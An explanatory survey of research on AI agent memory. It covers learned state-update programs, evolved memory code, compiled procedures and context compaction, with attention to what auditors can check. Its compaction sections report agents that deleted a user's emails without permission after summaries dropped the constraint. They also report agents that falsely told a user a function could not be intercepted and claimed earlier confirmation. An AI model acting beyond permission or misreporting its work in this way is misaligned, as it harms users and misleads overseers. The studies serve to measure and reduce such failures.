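The comparison still matters if someone changes the model, because a state that is sufficient for one policy may leave out something another needs. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a weaker model may depend on facts that a stronger one can infer, and they recommend running the search again for a new model. Otherwise, the evidence that the state is enough comes from a different agent.

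An auditor also has to know which agent was running during an incident. Suppose a company replaces a full-history agent with one that uses a compact state, then investigates something the old agent did. Running the new program over the old log would produce a short, readable state for every step, but the old agent never read them.

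## How the programs are found and how well agents perform with them

Chittepu and colleagues find each state-update program with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidates, makes new ones by changing or combining old ones, and favours those that score well. A language model writes the new candidates, and the score is the agent's success rate minus a small penalty for each token the agent reads.

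### One round of the search

The pool starts with a single program that adds every action and observation to a list. The full-history agent also attempts all the training tasks, and the system saves these runs for comparison. Each round then has five steps:

1. The system draws three programs from the pool and takes the one with the best score as a parent. Half the time it also picks a second parent in the same way.
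2. A language model called the reflector reads the parent's runs next to those of the full-history agent. For each failed task, it has to say where the agent went wrong and what information the state lacked. For successful tasks, it looks for entries the program could drop.
3. A second model, the proposer, reads the parent's code and the reflector's comments and writes a new program. With one parent this is a mutation, and with two it is a crossover, which should combine the useful parts of both.
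4. The agent attempts every training task once with the new program. The program is feasible if it meets the 90% floor on success and needs fewer tokens than the starting program.
5. If the program isn't feasible, the reflector compares the new runs with the old ones and the proposer revises the code. The system allows up to three such repairs, then adds only the best-scoring version to the pool.

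GPT-5.6 Luna serves as the reflector, the proposer and the policy. The search is set to run for ten rounds on each ALFWorld task type and five on each ScienceWorld task type, and then returns the best program it has found.

Suppose a new program misses the sentence "In it, you see a mug 1", as in the earlier example. With the full history, the agent opens the cabinet and takes the mug, but with the new program it opens the cabinet and leaves without the mug. The reflector can compare the two runs and find that the mug never reached the state, and the proposer can then add a pattern for "in it". This only works if one of the training tasks has a mug in a closed cabinet.

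### Cost, repairs and luck

Across all ten task types, the search took 860 calls to the reflector and proposer and 5,948 attempts at training tasks. The calls used 17.7 million tokens, not counting what the agent read during the attempts.

Whether the search saves tokens overall depends on how long the tasks are. The Pick & Place search used 2.0 million tokens, and its program saves 199 tokens per step, so the agent has to take about 10,000 steps to make up for the search. The BabyAI search used 8.6 million tokens, but its program saves about 1.8 million per episode, so the agent makes up for the search in five episodes.

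The proposer's first program was feasible for only two of the ten task types. Over all ten searches, the best program so far improved 26 times, and 16 of those improvements came only after a repair. Results from another field also favour repairs. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave several search methods the same number of tokens to write programs for 40 optimisation problems. Repeatedly revising a program in response to test results beat both writing many separate programs and a search that kept an archive of earlier ones. The model fully repaired 52% of partly failing programs on the next try when it saw error messages and results for each test case, against 36% when it saw only the total score and the number of valid cases.

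Chittepu and colleagues did not test their search without the pool or without crossover, so we don't know whether it needs them. Their procedure creates every new program by mutation or crossover, so their observation that every improvement began that way doesn't show whether crossover is needed.

The number of attempts may help explain why the programs for Two Objects and Forces are little more than a list of recent steps. Each round can test at most four programs, the first proposal and three repairs. Ten rounds and the starting program therefore allow at most 41 programs. Testing each on 12 training tasks takes 492 attempts, exactly the number reported for Two Objects. Forces also used its maximum, 504. If both searches followed the published procedure, the first proposal and the first two repairs failed in every round.

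The searches for Pick & Place, Clean & Place, Heat & Place and Cool & Place used 768 to 888 attempts each, more than the published settings allow. These are the four ALFWorld task types with the largest savings. Two Objects may therefore have had a shorter search as well as a harder task.

Luck can also affect which program the system selects, because it never retests a program to check its score. In Genetics, which has six training tasks, one lucky success raises a program's success rate by 17 percentage points. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, studied this problem in searches for systems that answer competition maths questions. When they retested the selected systems ten times on the questions used to select them, accuracy fell below the original scores. They recommend using few resources to test all candidates, then retesting the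 most promising ones with more repetitions.

Chittepu and colleagues measured the results below on tasks that the search never used, so a lucky training score can't inflate them. Such a score may still have led the search to return a worse program than it could have.

### Success and tokens on new tasks

The test set has 254 held-out tasks, 202 from ALFWorld and 52 from ScienceWorld. The policy is again GPT-5.6 Luna, prompted in the ReAct style. OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-5.6 Luna*, describes the model as suited to cost-sensitive, high-volume work and roughly equivalent to the "nano" tier of earlier GPT-5 families. Chittepu and colleagues chose it because the search needs many attempts.

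The researchers ran all 254 tasks three times with each type of memory. Average success was 81.9% with the learned programs, 80.2% with the full history, and 71.9% with a window of recent steps about as long as the learned state.

Agents do 1.7 percentage points better with the learned programs than with the full history, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.8 to +5.3, so the true difference could be a small loss, nothing or a modest gain. They do 10.0 points better with the programs than with the window (95% interval 5.9 to 13.9), which is clear evidence that the programs select information better than a simple cut-off does.

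The table gives success averaged over the three runs. The token figures are averages per step from the main evaluation.

| Task type | Held-out tasks | Full history | Learned program | Recent window | Tokens, full → learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | 47 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 70.2% | 281 → 82 (−71%) |
| Look in Light | 19 | 98.2% | 100% | 94.7% | 296 → 247 (−17%) |
| Clean & Place | 46 | 69.6% | 73.2% | 70.3% | 519 → 245 (−53%) |
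| Heat & Place | 27 | 77.8% | 85.2% | 60.5% | 555 → 172 (−69%) |
| Cool & Place | 34 | 74.5% | 72.5% | 60.8% | 561 → 167 (−70%) |
| Two Objects | 29 | 92.0% | 88.5% | 90.8% | 430 → 402 (−7%) |
| Lifespan | 12 | 86.1% | 91.7% | 88.9% | 260 → 136 (−48%) |
| Forces | 12 | 63.9% | 69.4% | 69.4% | 394 → 412 (+5%) |
| Classification | 16 | 43.8% | 45.8% | 41.7% | 395 → 169 (−57%) |
| Genetics | 12 | 69.4% | 86.1% | 86.1% | 401 → 247 (−38%) |

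About nine-tenths of the programs' lead over the window comes from Pick & Place, Heat & Place and Cool & Place. In Pick & Place, the learned state is so short that a window of the same length holds only two steps. The window soon no longer shows which cupboards the agent has searched, while the program keeps a list of them.

The reduction in input tokens is largest on long tasks. In BabyAI, the agent's average input per call fell by 95%, from 3,967 tokens to 218, and stayed at about 250 from step 25 onward. Over a whole episode, total input was 66,000 tokens instead of 1.89 million. The difference in success was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), but with only 50 test tasks, a sizeable difference could go undetected.

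### Why the gain on Forces is noise

In the first of the three runs, the agent solved 75% of the Forces tasks with the learned program and 42% with the full history. The Forces program never discards anything within an episode, so the agent read the same content in both cases, and the large gap may not reflect a real improvement.

The full-history agent solved 5, 11 and 7 of the 12 tasks in its three runs. Its average is 63.9%, compared with 69.4% for the learned program, so most of the apparent gain disappears.

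Even much larger test sets produce some noise of this kind. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems. The success rates of an agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero, which should make its output repeatable, did not remove the variation.

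The Forces results also cast doubt on Chittepu and colleagues' finding that agents with the learned programs are the most consistent from run to run. Over all tasks, the standard deviation was 0.7 points with the learned programs and 1.0 with the full history. But three runs are too few to measure consistency well. In Forces, the standard deviation was 4.8 points with the learned programs and 25.5 with the full history, even though the content was the same.

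### Comparison with model-written summaries

Chittepu and colleagues also compared their programs with two agents that use model-written summaries. The first is the summariser described earlier, whose instructions stay fixed. The second uses ACON, a method that improves those instructions based on failures.

*ACON* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first runs an agent on training tasks with its full history and with summaries, then selects the tasks that the agent solves only with the full history. A language model compares the two records of each task and explains what the summary lost. Another call uses these explanations to rewrite the instructions for writing summaries. The system tries several versions and keeps the best. In a second stage, a model identifies which information the agent used in tasks it solved with summaries, and revises the instructions to make the summaries shorter.

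This is close to what the reflector and proposer do, but ACON produces instructions that a model must interpret each time it writes a summary, while Chittepu and colleagues' search produces code that runs without a model.

The next table shows success in a single evaluation, with the agent's average input tokens per step in brackets. The token counts for the summariser and ACON exclude the tokens used to write the summaries.

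| Task type | Learned program | Fixed summariser | ACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | 96% (82) | 94% (211) | 100% (183) |
| Look in Light | 100% (247) | 95% (207) | 83% (200) |
| Clean & Place | 72% (245) | 67% (245) | 67% (207) |
| Heat & Place | 85% (172) | 63% (256) | 25% (201) |
| Cool & Place | 74% (167) | 59% (252) | 83% (216) |
| Two Objects | 86% (402) | 83% (245) | 42% (203) |
| Lifespan | 92% (136) | 92% (236) | 83% (229) |
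| Forces | 75% (412) | 33% (265) | 50% (208) |
| Classification | 44% (169) | 50% (246) | 38% (239) |
| Genetics | 83% (247) | 58% (237) | 58% (209) |

Over all 254 tasks, these rates come to 81% for the learned programs and 72% for the fixed summariser. The summariser therefore did about as well as the window of recent steps, although it needed extra model calls.

The ACON results are harder to trust because four of its six ALFWorld scores are impossible with the stated number of test tasks. In Heat & Place, for example, ACON's score is 25%, but 6 successes out of 27 would round to 22% and 7 to 26%. All six scores fit a test of 12 tasks per type, which suggests that ACON ran on a smaller set.

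The conditions also didn't suit ACON. Kang and colleagues got the best balance of cost and success by summarising only once the history passed 4,096 tokens, and found that much lower thresholds reduced success. In ALFWorld, the full-history agent reads at most 561 tokens per step on average, so Chittepu and colleagues must have set the threshold far lower.

ACON's results elsewhere are mixed. Kang and colleagues tested it on AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The success rate was 56.5% with ACON, 56.0% with the full history and 43.5% with a general instruction to summarise. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried ACON's AppWorld instructions with a newer model, MiniMax-M3, in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*. The success rate was 62.2% with ACON, 71.4% with an ordinary summarising prompt and 85.7% with the full history. Min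 and colleagues were testing their own rival method, which reached 77.1%.

They also found that summaries made success less repeatable. With the full history, the agent solved 94% of the tasks in at least one of two runs and 77% in both. With ACON, the figures were 77% and 47%. Chittepu and colleagues did not include the summariser or ACON in their three repeated runs, so chance may explain much of the differences for single task types in the table.

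### Moving a program to another model

To check whether the programs work only with the model used in the search, Chittepu and colleagues gave them unchanged to Qwen-3.5-397B and repeated the ALFWorld tests. Qwen's success rate was 1.5 points lower with the programs than with the full history (confidence interval −5.9 to +2.5). Most of the token savings carried over. They were between 64% and 69% in the three task types with the largest savings, but fell to zero in Two Objects. The largest drop in success was in Look in Light, from 95% to 84%, a difference of two tasks.

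This is a good result, but the method doesn't guarantee it, because the search selects each state to suit GPT-5.6 Luna. Suppose a program deletes the sink's location once the agent has found the apple. A model that guesses the sink's name correctly can carry on, but one that doesn't has to search the kitchen again.

The Qwen test also doesn't cover a move to a weaker model, because with the full history, Qwen solved about 90% of the ALFWorld tasks, against 85% for Luna in the main evaluation.

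Min and colleagues' results show how much the choice of model can matter for summaries. The ordinary summarising prompt that reached 71.4% with MiniMax-M3 reached only 46.1% with Kimi-K2.7-Code, although the two models did almost equally well with the full history. Their own prompt, developed with MiniMax-M3, worked even better with Kimi, at 84.5%. The same model wrote the summaries and acted on them, so either job could account for the differences.

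### How far the results reach

All these tests use text environments whose replies follow fixed templates. The learned programs had a success rate of 86% in new ALFWorld rooms and 81% in rooms from the training set. But the new rooms use the same sentences, so this is weak evidence that the programs would do as well with web pages, error messages or people, whose wording varies much more.

Chittepu and colleagues also ran the search with only one random seed. The three evaluation runs retest each finished program but don't repeat the search. A second search might find a smaller state, fail to find a compact one, or return a program that succeeds as often but keeps different facts.

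Each task type also has its own program, so the task's type has to be known before the agent starts. This is easy in ALFWorld, which has six types with fixed names, but an office assistant might get a request that fits none of the types it has programs for, or that combines several.

The score does not reward readability or count the length of the code that produces the state, so a program can shorten the state by using more code. The Heat & Place program cut the agent's input by 69% and is 428 lines long. The eight programs that do more than store recent steps total 2,193 lines, and an auditor may have to check every line to understand how the programs produce the entries.

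## Other designs that store memory as code

In Chittepu and colleagues' design, a language model writes the state-update program before the agent starts work, and ordinary code then computes every state. Other researchers use code for facts about a user, for a system that stores and finds past experience, or for a procedure that the agent has to follow. In all of these other designs, a model still does some of the memory work while the agent is in use, so an auditor has to know which parts came from code and which from the model.

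### Facts about a user

Li (2026), in *User as Code*, describes a memory for personal assistants, which have to connect things that their users said months apart. After each conversation, a language model extracts every fact it finds, converts words like "yesterday" into dates, and adds the facts to a list. Nothing changes or removes earlier entries. From time to time, another model call reads the whole list and writes a fresh set of Python objects, which code can search, count and compare. The model also writes rules as Python functions. These run whenever the objects change, and any warnings appear at the start of the next conversation without the user having to ask.

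In Li's main example, a user called Jessica mentions in March 2024 that she has a severe penicillin allergy. Ten months later she mentions that a doctor has prescribed amoxicillin for a sinus infection. Both statements go on the fact list, and the model turns them into objects that include these entries:

```
Allergy(allergen="Penicillin", drug_class="penicillin")
Medication(name="Amoxicillin", drug_class="penicillin")
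```

One rule compares every current medication with every allergy and raises an alert if `med.drug_class == allergy.drug_class`. In Jessica's case, both classes are "penicillin", so she gets an alert. The rule runs without a language model and gives the same result every time.

But Jessica never said that amoxicillin is a penicillin, and it isn't in the fact list either. The model added this classification when it wrote the objects. If it had put "antibiotic" for the medication instead, the two values would have differed and the rule would have given no warning. Rerunning the rule checks the comparison but not the classification it depends on. As Li puts it, "correct computation is not correct logic", and the rules can also be wrong because a model wrote them.

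The design uses an append-only list because models lose facts when they edit code. When Li had the model rewrite a single code file after each conversation, each rewrite dropped some older facts, and the model answered 65.7% of 300 questions about long conversations correctly. It answered 75.7% correctly with just a list of facts, and 78.0% with objects rebuilt from the whole list.

An auditor can also compare the objects with the list. This matters most for long histories, because the model can read only 500,000 characters of the list at once. In Li's tests, the list passed that limit at around 100 conversations, and the system then silently left out the end, where the newest facts are.

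### What running code adds

Code helps most with questions that depend on every record, such as what a user's meals cost on average in 2024. Li tested 100 questions of this kind, each about a set of 20 to 500 records. *User as Code* got 99% right. Li also tested two systems that retrieve the records most similar to the question. Li's simplified version of MemMachine got 43%, and Mem0 got 6%. In one case with 50 meals, MemMachine found 46 of them and gave an average of $46.85 instead of the correct $48.20. Mem0 found one meal and declined to answer.

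However, a model that had all the raw records and could run Python over them got 100%, and the same model without Python got 94%. The large advantage over retrieval therefore comes from having every record and, to a lesser extent, from running code, rather than from Li's objects. The records in this test were also already structured, so the test skipped the step in which a model turns conversation into data, which is where the amoxicillin classification happened. The objects do save money when there are several questions about the same user. Building them costs more than answering a single question from the raw records, but the savings cover that cost after 3 to 11 questions.

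On ordinary recall, Li's system answered 78.8% of 600 questions correctly, against 79.8% for a model that read the full conversations, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the code objects contributed little to this accuracy. To answer a question, the system's model reads up to 6,000 characters of the code, the 20 most similar facts from the list, and 10 excerpts from the original conversations. On the 300-question subset, leaving out the code lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 76.7%, which could be chance. Leaving out the facts lowered it to 68.7%, and leaving out the excerpts lowered it to 70.7%.

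For an everyday question, then, the answer probably depends more on similarity search than on the readable objects. An auditor can usually repeat the search and get the same list. But the ranking comes from comparing long lists of numbers, so there is no readable reason why one fact ranked 20th and another ranked 21st and was left out. After the search, a model still has to combine everything into an answer.

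The 6,000-character limit also means the answering model may not have read every entry in the code. One file Li examined was 12,222 characters long, so the model would have seen only about half of it.

### Storage and search

Li designed the two phases by hand, whereas *M★* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a search to generate the memory system. Its method, MSTAR, produces Python programs that store experience from past tasks for use in new ones. Each program has a schema, logic and instructions. The schema specifies what each record and query contains. The logic consists of one function that writes records and another that reads them. The instructions tell the agent, in ordinary text, what to extract from an experience, how to ask for it later, and how to use the results.

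The search is much like the one Chittepu and colleagues use. A model revises programs after looking at tasks where the agent did badly. The search starts with three simple programs and runs for 20 rounds.

The program it found for ALFWorld tasks in new rooms shows how much of such a memory is readable. Each record lists, among other things, an object, a destination and a required condition such as "clean". When a new task arrives, the program gives each record 6 points if the object matches, 5 if the destination matches, 5 if the condition matches, and 1 for every word the record shares with the request.

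Suppose the task is to put a clean apple in the fridge. A record about putting a hot apple in the fridge gets 11 points for its matches, and one about putting a clean lettuce in the fridge gets 10. An auditor can work out by hand that the hot apple record ranks higher if both records share the same number of words with the request, even though only the lettuce record shows how to clean something.

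The program passes the six top-ranked records to a language model, which writes step-by-step advice, and the agent reads only that advice. If the advice leaves out the washing, the auditor can't tell why from the code.

Pan and colleagues examined seven final programs. In all of them, a model fills in the records and writes the queries. Five also call a model when reading from memory, and four use similarity search. Only the program for ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms does neither, so an auditor could fully reproduce its lookups, and no other program's, with ordinary code. The search that produces the programs scores them by task performance alone, so it does not reward reproducible lookups.

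### How well the evolved programs work

With GPT-5.4 mini as the agent, MSTAR scored higher than nine other methods on seven of eight measures. Its largest gains were on professional questions that a model grades against experts' criteria. It scored 0.586 out of 1 on finance, against 0.449 for the next best method, and 0.660 on law, against 0.568. On questions about long conversations, its score for word overlap with the correct answer was 0.459, against 0.373.

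The ALFWorld results are less impressive. In new rooms, MSTAR succeeded on 88.1% of tasks and the next best method on 85.7%, a difference of one task out of 42. In familiar rooms, MSTAR succeeded on 70%, while a method that improves the agent's prompt and adds similarity search reached 82%. This is the only measure on which another method beat MSTAR, and the program tested was also the most reproducible one, but a single case can't show that reproducibility caused the lower score.

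Pan and colleagues also repeated the search with five random seeds on three of the benchmarks, and 14 of the 15 runs beat the strongest alternative. On the conversation questions, the five scores ranged from 0.364 to 0.463, so the headline score of 0.459 is near the top of that range.

Experiments on the same questions show that the code and the instructions both matter. When the search could change only the code, the score fell from 0.459 to 0.353. When it could change only the instructions, the score was 0.256, the same as plain similarity search without evolution. Always revising the best program, instead of sometimes choosing a weaker one, gave 0.381, but this is within the range of the five full runs, so it is only weak evidence that sometimes choosing a weaker program helps.

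The drop to 0.353 indicates that reading the Python functions is not enough for an audit, because a good part of the program's performance comes from text that a model has to interpret.

The programs also transfer poorly. Pan and colleagues tested programs evolved for one benchmark on others, in six combinations. Five did worse than a simple starting program, and all six did worse than the program evolved for the benchmark being tested. As with Chittepu and colleagues' programs, each kind of work therefore needs its own program. The seven final programs range from 276 to 1,184 lines.

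*Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) describes a similar method called ALMA. A model writes memory designs as Python code, tests them, and keeps all of them in an archive. It favours designs that have done well but have rarely been revisited. ALMA produced 43 designs for each of four text environments, including ALFWorld, and its best designs beat human-made ones in all four. Xiong and colleagues list interpretability as an advantage of code. But their designs can call language models to extract insights and use similarity search to find them, so readable code can still leave the most important choices to a model.

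### Procedures

Agents in banks and clinics have to follow set procedures, which usually sit in the prompt as long text. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns such procedures into pseudo-code, a simplified program that the agent reads and follows. An ordinary program, the compiler, does the translation without a language model. It takes rules that are already machine-readable and converts all 830 tasks of a customer-service benchmark in about a tenth of a second.

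A second program, called a stack machine, tracks which step the agent is on. Suppose a customer applies for a credit card. In the main function, the agent must collect the customer's details, check that the username exists, and refuse the application if it doesn't. When the agent reaches the check, the stack machine pauses the main function and shows only the instructions for the check. The agent looks up the username with a tool and reports whether it exists, quoting part of the tool's output as evidence. The stack machine saves that report and resumes the main function at the next step. The "stack" is the pile of functions that the agent has started but not finished.

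Yu and colleagues compared three versions on 125 banking tasks: the original text of the rules, the full pseudo-code as text, and the pseudo-code with the stack machine. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed correctly.

| Model | Original text | Pseudo-code as text | With stack machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4 | 86.4 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6 | 85.6 | 88.8 |
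| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6 | 81.6 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2 | 86.4 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6 | 68.8 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8 | 75.2 | 48.8 |

The pseudo-code never did worse than the original text. The stack machine helped the two strongest models and badly hurt the two weakest. Results from other areas, such as healthcare and hotels, fit this pattern. Across all seven areas, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 58 tasks only with the stack machine and 19 only without it. Across six areas, Qwen2.5-7B solved 59 tasks only with the stack machine and 237 only without it.

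DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved on the banking tasks mainly by refusing when it should. Of the 86 cases that called for a refusal, it handled 68.6% correctly with the original text, 93.0% with the pseudo-code and 100% with the stack machine. But with the stack machine, the model read an average of about 169,000 tokens per task, roughly twice as many as with the pseudo-code alone.

When Yu and colleagues asked the weaker models where they were in the procedure, the models could nearly always reconstruct their position, so they had not simply lost track. But GPT-4o-mini often kept making checks after it had completed the customer's request. Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.2% with the whole program visible below the current function, almost the same as before, so the problem was not that the stack machine hid the rest of the procedure. A memory format that helps one agent perform better and makes it easier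 to audit can therefore make another agent perform worse.

### When the agent reports on itself

The stack machine logs which checks the agent started and finished, and whether the agent acted before finishing them. It doesn't stop the agent from acting early, and Yu and colleagues recommend separate hard limits for actions that the agent can't undo.

The check results are a weaker record because the agent reports them itself. In the mug task, code read the agent's location directly from the observation. Here, the model reads the tool's output and reports that the rule holds. If it misreads the output, the saved result is false, and the procedure continues as if the check had succeeded. Yu and colleagues prove that their pseudo-code preserves the original rules, but the proof assumes that the agent reports its checks faithfully.

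An auditor can catch an agent's false report by comparing it with the tool's output, as long as the log includes both. For simple checks, such as whether a username exists, code could presumably read the output directly, so the agent wouldn't need to report it. That is harder when a check requires judgment, such as whether a customer has really agreed to something.

### Memory that nobody can read

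The designs above give the agent its memory as text, so an auditor who saves the agent's full input can at least read everything the agent received.

The system in *MemCompiler* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), built for agents that act in simulated homes and laboratories, is an exception. Its "compiler" is a trained language model, whereas Yu and colleagues' is an ordinary program. At each step, it reads the current observation, experiences from earlier tasks, and a short record of progress that it maintains. It then writes advice for the agent. It also sends 16 vectors straight into the agent's input, where they take the place of words.

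The vectors are meant to carry visual and spatial details that are hard to put into words. Training penalizes vectors that resemble the model's internal representation of the text, which pushes them to hold information that the text does not.

The vectors do affect how well the agent performs. In a simulated home where the agent works from images, it completed 54.7% of tasks with both text and vectors and 47.1% with text alone. On tasks that test visual recognition, the figures were 60% and 42%. In ALFWorld, with a different model as the agent, adding vectors produced a smaller gain, from 78.9% to 82.2%. An auditor with a perfect log of the written advice would therefore still be missing something that helped the agent succeed.

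### Which steps still need a model

The table compares these systems with Chittepu and colleagues' programs. Its third column covers only what an auditor can reproduce from saved records without calling a language model.

| Design | What an auditor can read | What an auditor can replay | What a model still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chittepu and colleagues' state-update programs | The state and the code that computes it | Every state | Chooses actions |
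| Li's user memory | Facts, Python objects and rules | Rules and calculations | Extracts facts, writes objects and rules, composes answers |
| Pan and colleagues' evolved programs | Code, instructions and stored records | Scoring by fixed rules, such as matching words | Fills in records, writes queries, often turns results into advice, chooses actions |
| Yu and colleagues' compiled procedures | The procedure, the current step and reported results | The translation into pseudo-code, and the agent's place in it | Carries out checks, reports their results, chooses actions |
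| Ding and colleagues' trained compiler | Advice and progress record, but not the vectors | Logged changes to the progress record | Updates the record, writes advice, produces vectors, chooses actions |

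## What is lost or invented when history becomes memory

Coding agents often work for hours and build up more history than a language model can read at once. Most handle this by compaction, in which a model replaces the history with a summary partway through the task. Researchers have found that some of these summaries leave out instructions from the user, and some contain claims that the history doesn't support. State-update programs can make the same errors, but an auditor can look for them in the code.

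### How compaction works

A model's context window is the limit on what it can read at once. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, explain that an agent's software usually starts compaction when the history fills 90% to 95% of this window. The software asks a model to summarise the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary. When the window fills again, the model summarises the old summary together with everything since. Anything one summary omits is therefore missing from later ones too, unless the agent comes across it again.

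Re-summarising the full history each time would avoid this build-up of losses, but it is slow and expensive. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) estimate that using Claude Fable 5 to cut a history of 800,000 tokens to 100,000 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes per request. They also point out that the model writes its summary before the next request arrives, so it has to predict what will matter. Whoever writes a state-update program has to predict this even earlier, before the task begins.

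### Which instructions disappear

Salle and colleagues measured the losses on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent gets a program it can run but not read, and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. The prompt states three rules against cheating only once, at the start: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't derive the new program from the old one. After each compaction, a judge model checked which rules the summary still contained.

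On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarising prompt had explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. When one of the researchers labelled 110 summaries by hand, most disagreements with the judge were over rules that only the judge had counted as kept, so the real losses may be slightly larger.

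Benchmark scores don't show this. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about as well when the software compacted their context at 160,000 tokens as at 380,000. An agent that has forgotten its progress can reread its own code on disk, but it can't recover the rules that way because they were never saved there.

Salle and colleagues then looked at 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents and identified 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction. The next summary lacked 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second judge model. It lacked only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% of those about what not to touch. If such a summary contains no instruction to leave a file alone, an auditor can't conclude that the user never gave one.

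The evidence is less clear on how often these losses lead to broken rules. On ProgramBench, agents broke a missing rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a rule the summary had kept. Among constraints that became relevant again in the real sessions, agents violated 7 of 24 missing ones and 26 of 137 kept ones. Both differences could be due to chance. With Claude Opus 4.6, 10 of the 12 ProgramBench runs that broke a rule did so before any compaction.

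*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence of harm. In one experiment, a user asked an agent to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but added "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, when the user told it only to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the constraint. When the user repeated the constraint straight after compaction, with the same summaries and inboxes, the agent deleted emails without permission in 13 sessions.

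Wang and colleagues also built a larger test called CONPACT. They inserted 15 constraints of this kind, one at a time, into the first message of a history about 100,000 tokens long. They then compacted the history and had a judge model check whether the constraint was still there. Across chat, tool use and web research, the compaction methods kept 17% of the constraints on average. In a separate test with 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, no method kept more than 28.6%.

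These losses are far greater than the 19% in Salle and colleagues' real sessions, probably because Wang and colleagues tested under harder conditions. They mostly used open-weight models and put their constraints into filler text, much of it made by joining separate conversations. Length also mattered, since the better methods kept about 90% when tool-use histories were only 10,000 tokens long.

Keeping users' constraints in a separate list recovered most of the loss. A small model reads each user message and copies any constraint to the list, which the system attaches to the summary. The list held 90% to 95% of the constraints, and with it the agents chose the compliant answer to a test question 93% to 96% of the time. Like the append-only facts in *User as Code*, its entries are safe from later rewriting.

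### Summaries and fixed rules compared

Compaction can shorten an agent's history by fixed rules, without using a model. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) compares two such methods with model-written summaries. The test case was a session with Pi, an open-source coding agent, in which a second model played the user. The user wanted to copy text from the terminal without stray spaces and line breaks. The agent decided to intercept Pi's own copy function, but compaction happened before it had written any code for this. It then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the function couldn't be intercepted.

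Woolford and Suzuki restarted this session many times from just before it was compacted, changing only the compaction method, and counted how often the agent carried out its original plan.

| Method | What the agent sees afterwards | Same text in every run? | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | The full history | Yes | 15 of 15 |
| TC (fixed rules) | All user messages and all the agent's visible text, word for word, with tool calls shortened | Yes | 24 of 35 |
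| pi-vcc (fixed rules) | The start of the user's request, lists of files, and the most recent part of the history | Yes | 12 of 35 |
| Pi's default | A summary written by the model | No | 13 of 35 |

TC, Woolford and Suzuki's own design, did clearly better than the summaries, but pi-vcc did not, so the choice of rules matters. In a pilot with another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, pi-vcc cut off the user's request without marking the cut, and in 5 of 10 runs the agent stopped to ask the user to finish the message. With the same model, a restricted version of TC kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs, while the summaries kept it in none. All of these results come from a single session, so the ranking could differ elsewhere.

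The summaries also contained false claims. In the main experiment, 26 of the 35 stated flatly that the agent could not intercept the copy function. The model that wrote them had not seen the private reasoning in which the agent had found a way to do it. Some agents then took the claim for their own finding, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that no suitable interface existed. These claims had no clear link to whether the main model kept its plan, but an auditor reading such a log could easily believe that the agent had run a test it never ran.

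The argument for fixed rules is that people can read them and know in advance what will be omitted. TC's rules, for example, keep every user message and drop the output of commands. A developer can also insert a test instruction into old logs, run the code and see whether the instruction survives. The same code will treat the same text the same way in use, whereas a model that kept an instruction in ten trial summaries may drop it from the eleventh.

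Code can also use space better when its developer knows what the memory is for. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that all later questions would be about whether an item was on the list. Answers based on its summary were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for checking whether an item is in a set, makes far fewer errors in the same space.

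Fixed rules can't capture a kind of information that nobody planned for. When Wang and colleagues kept only the last five turns of each history, almost none of the constraints from the first message survived. Chittepu and colleagues' design avoids this loss by putting the task instruction into the prompt at every step, so rules like the three in ProgramBench would stay there. But suppose an agent is halfway through heating a potato when the user adds that the microwave is broken and the agent should use the stove. The learned program for heating tasks has entries for the potato, its condition and the state of containers, but apparently nowhere to put this message. A summarising model would be able to interpret the message but, judging by the real sessions, might still leave out such an instruction about a third of the time.

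A designer could combine the two approaches by keeping the user's messages word for word, as TC does, and using a program to condense the observations. Restrictions that the agent reads in a document or on a web page could still be lost.

### Permissions that nobody gave

Models can invent information when they summarize, as well as omit it. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) looked for permissions and restrictions that models had made up. In Chu's simulated office and coding tasks, a ledger lists what the agent may do, what it may not do, and what needs someone's approval. A separate log records every event. Both exist independently of the model, so they can be used to check whether a statement in a summary is true.

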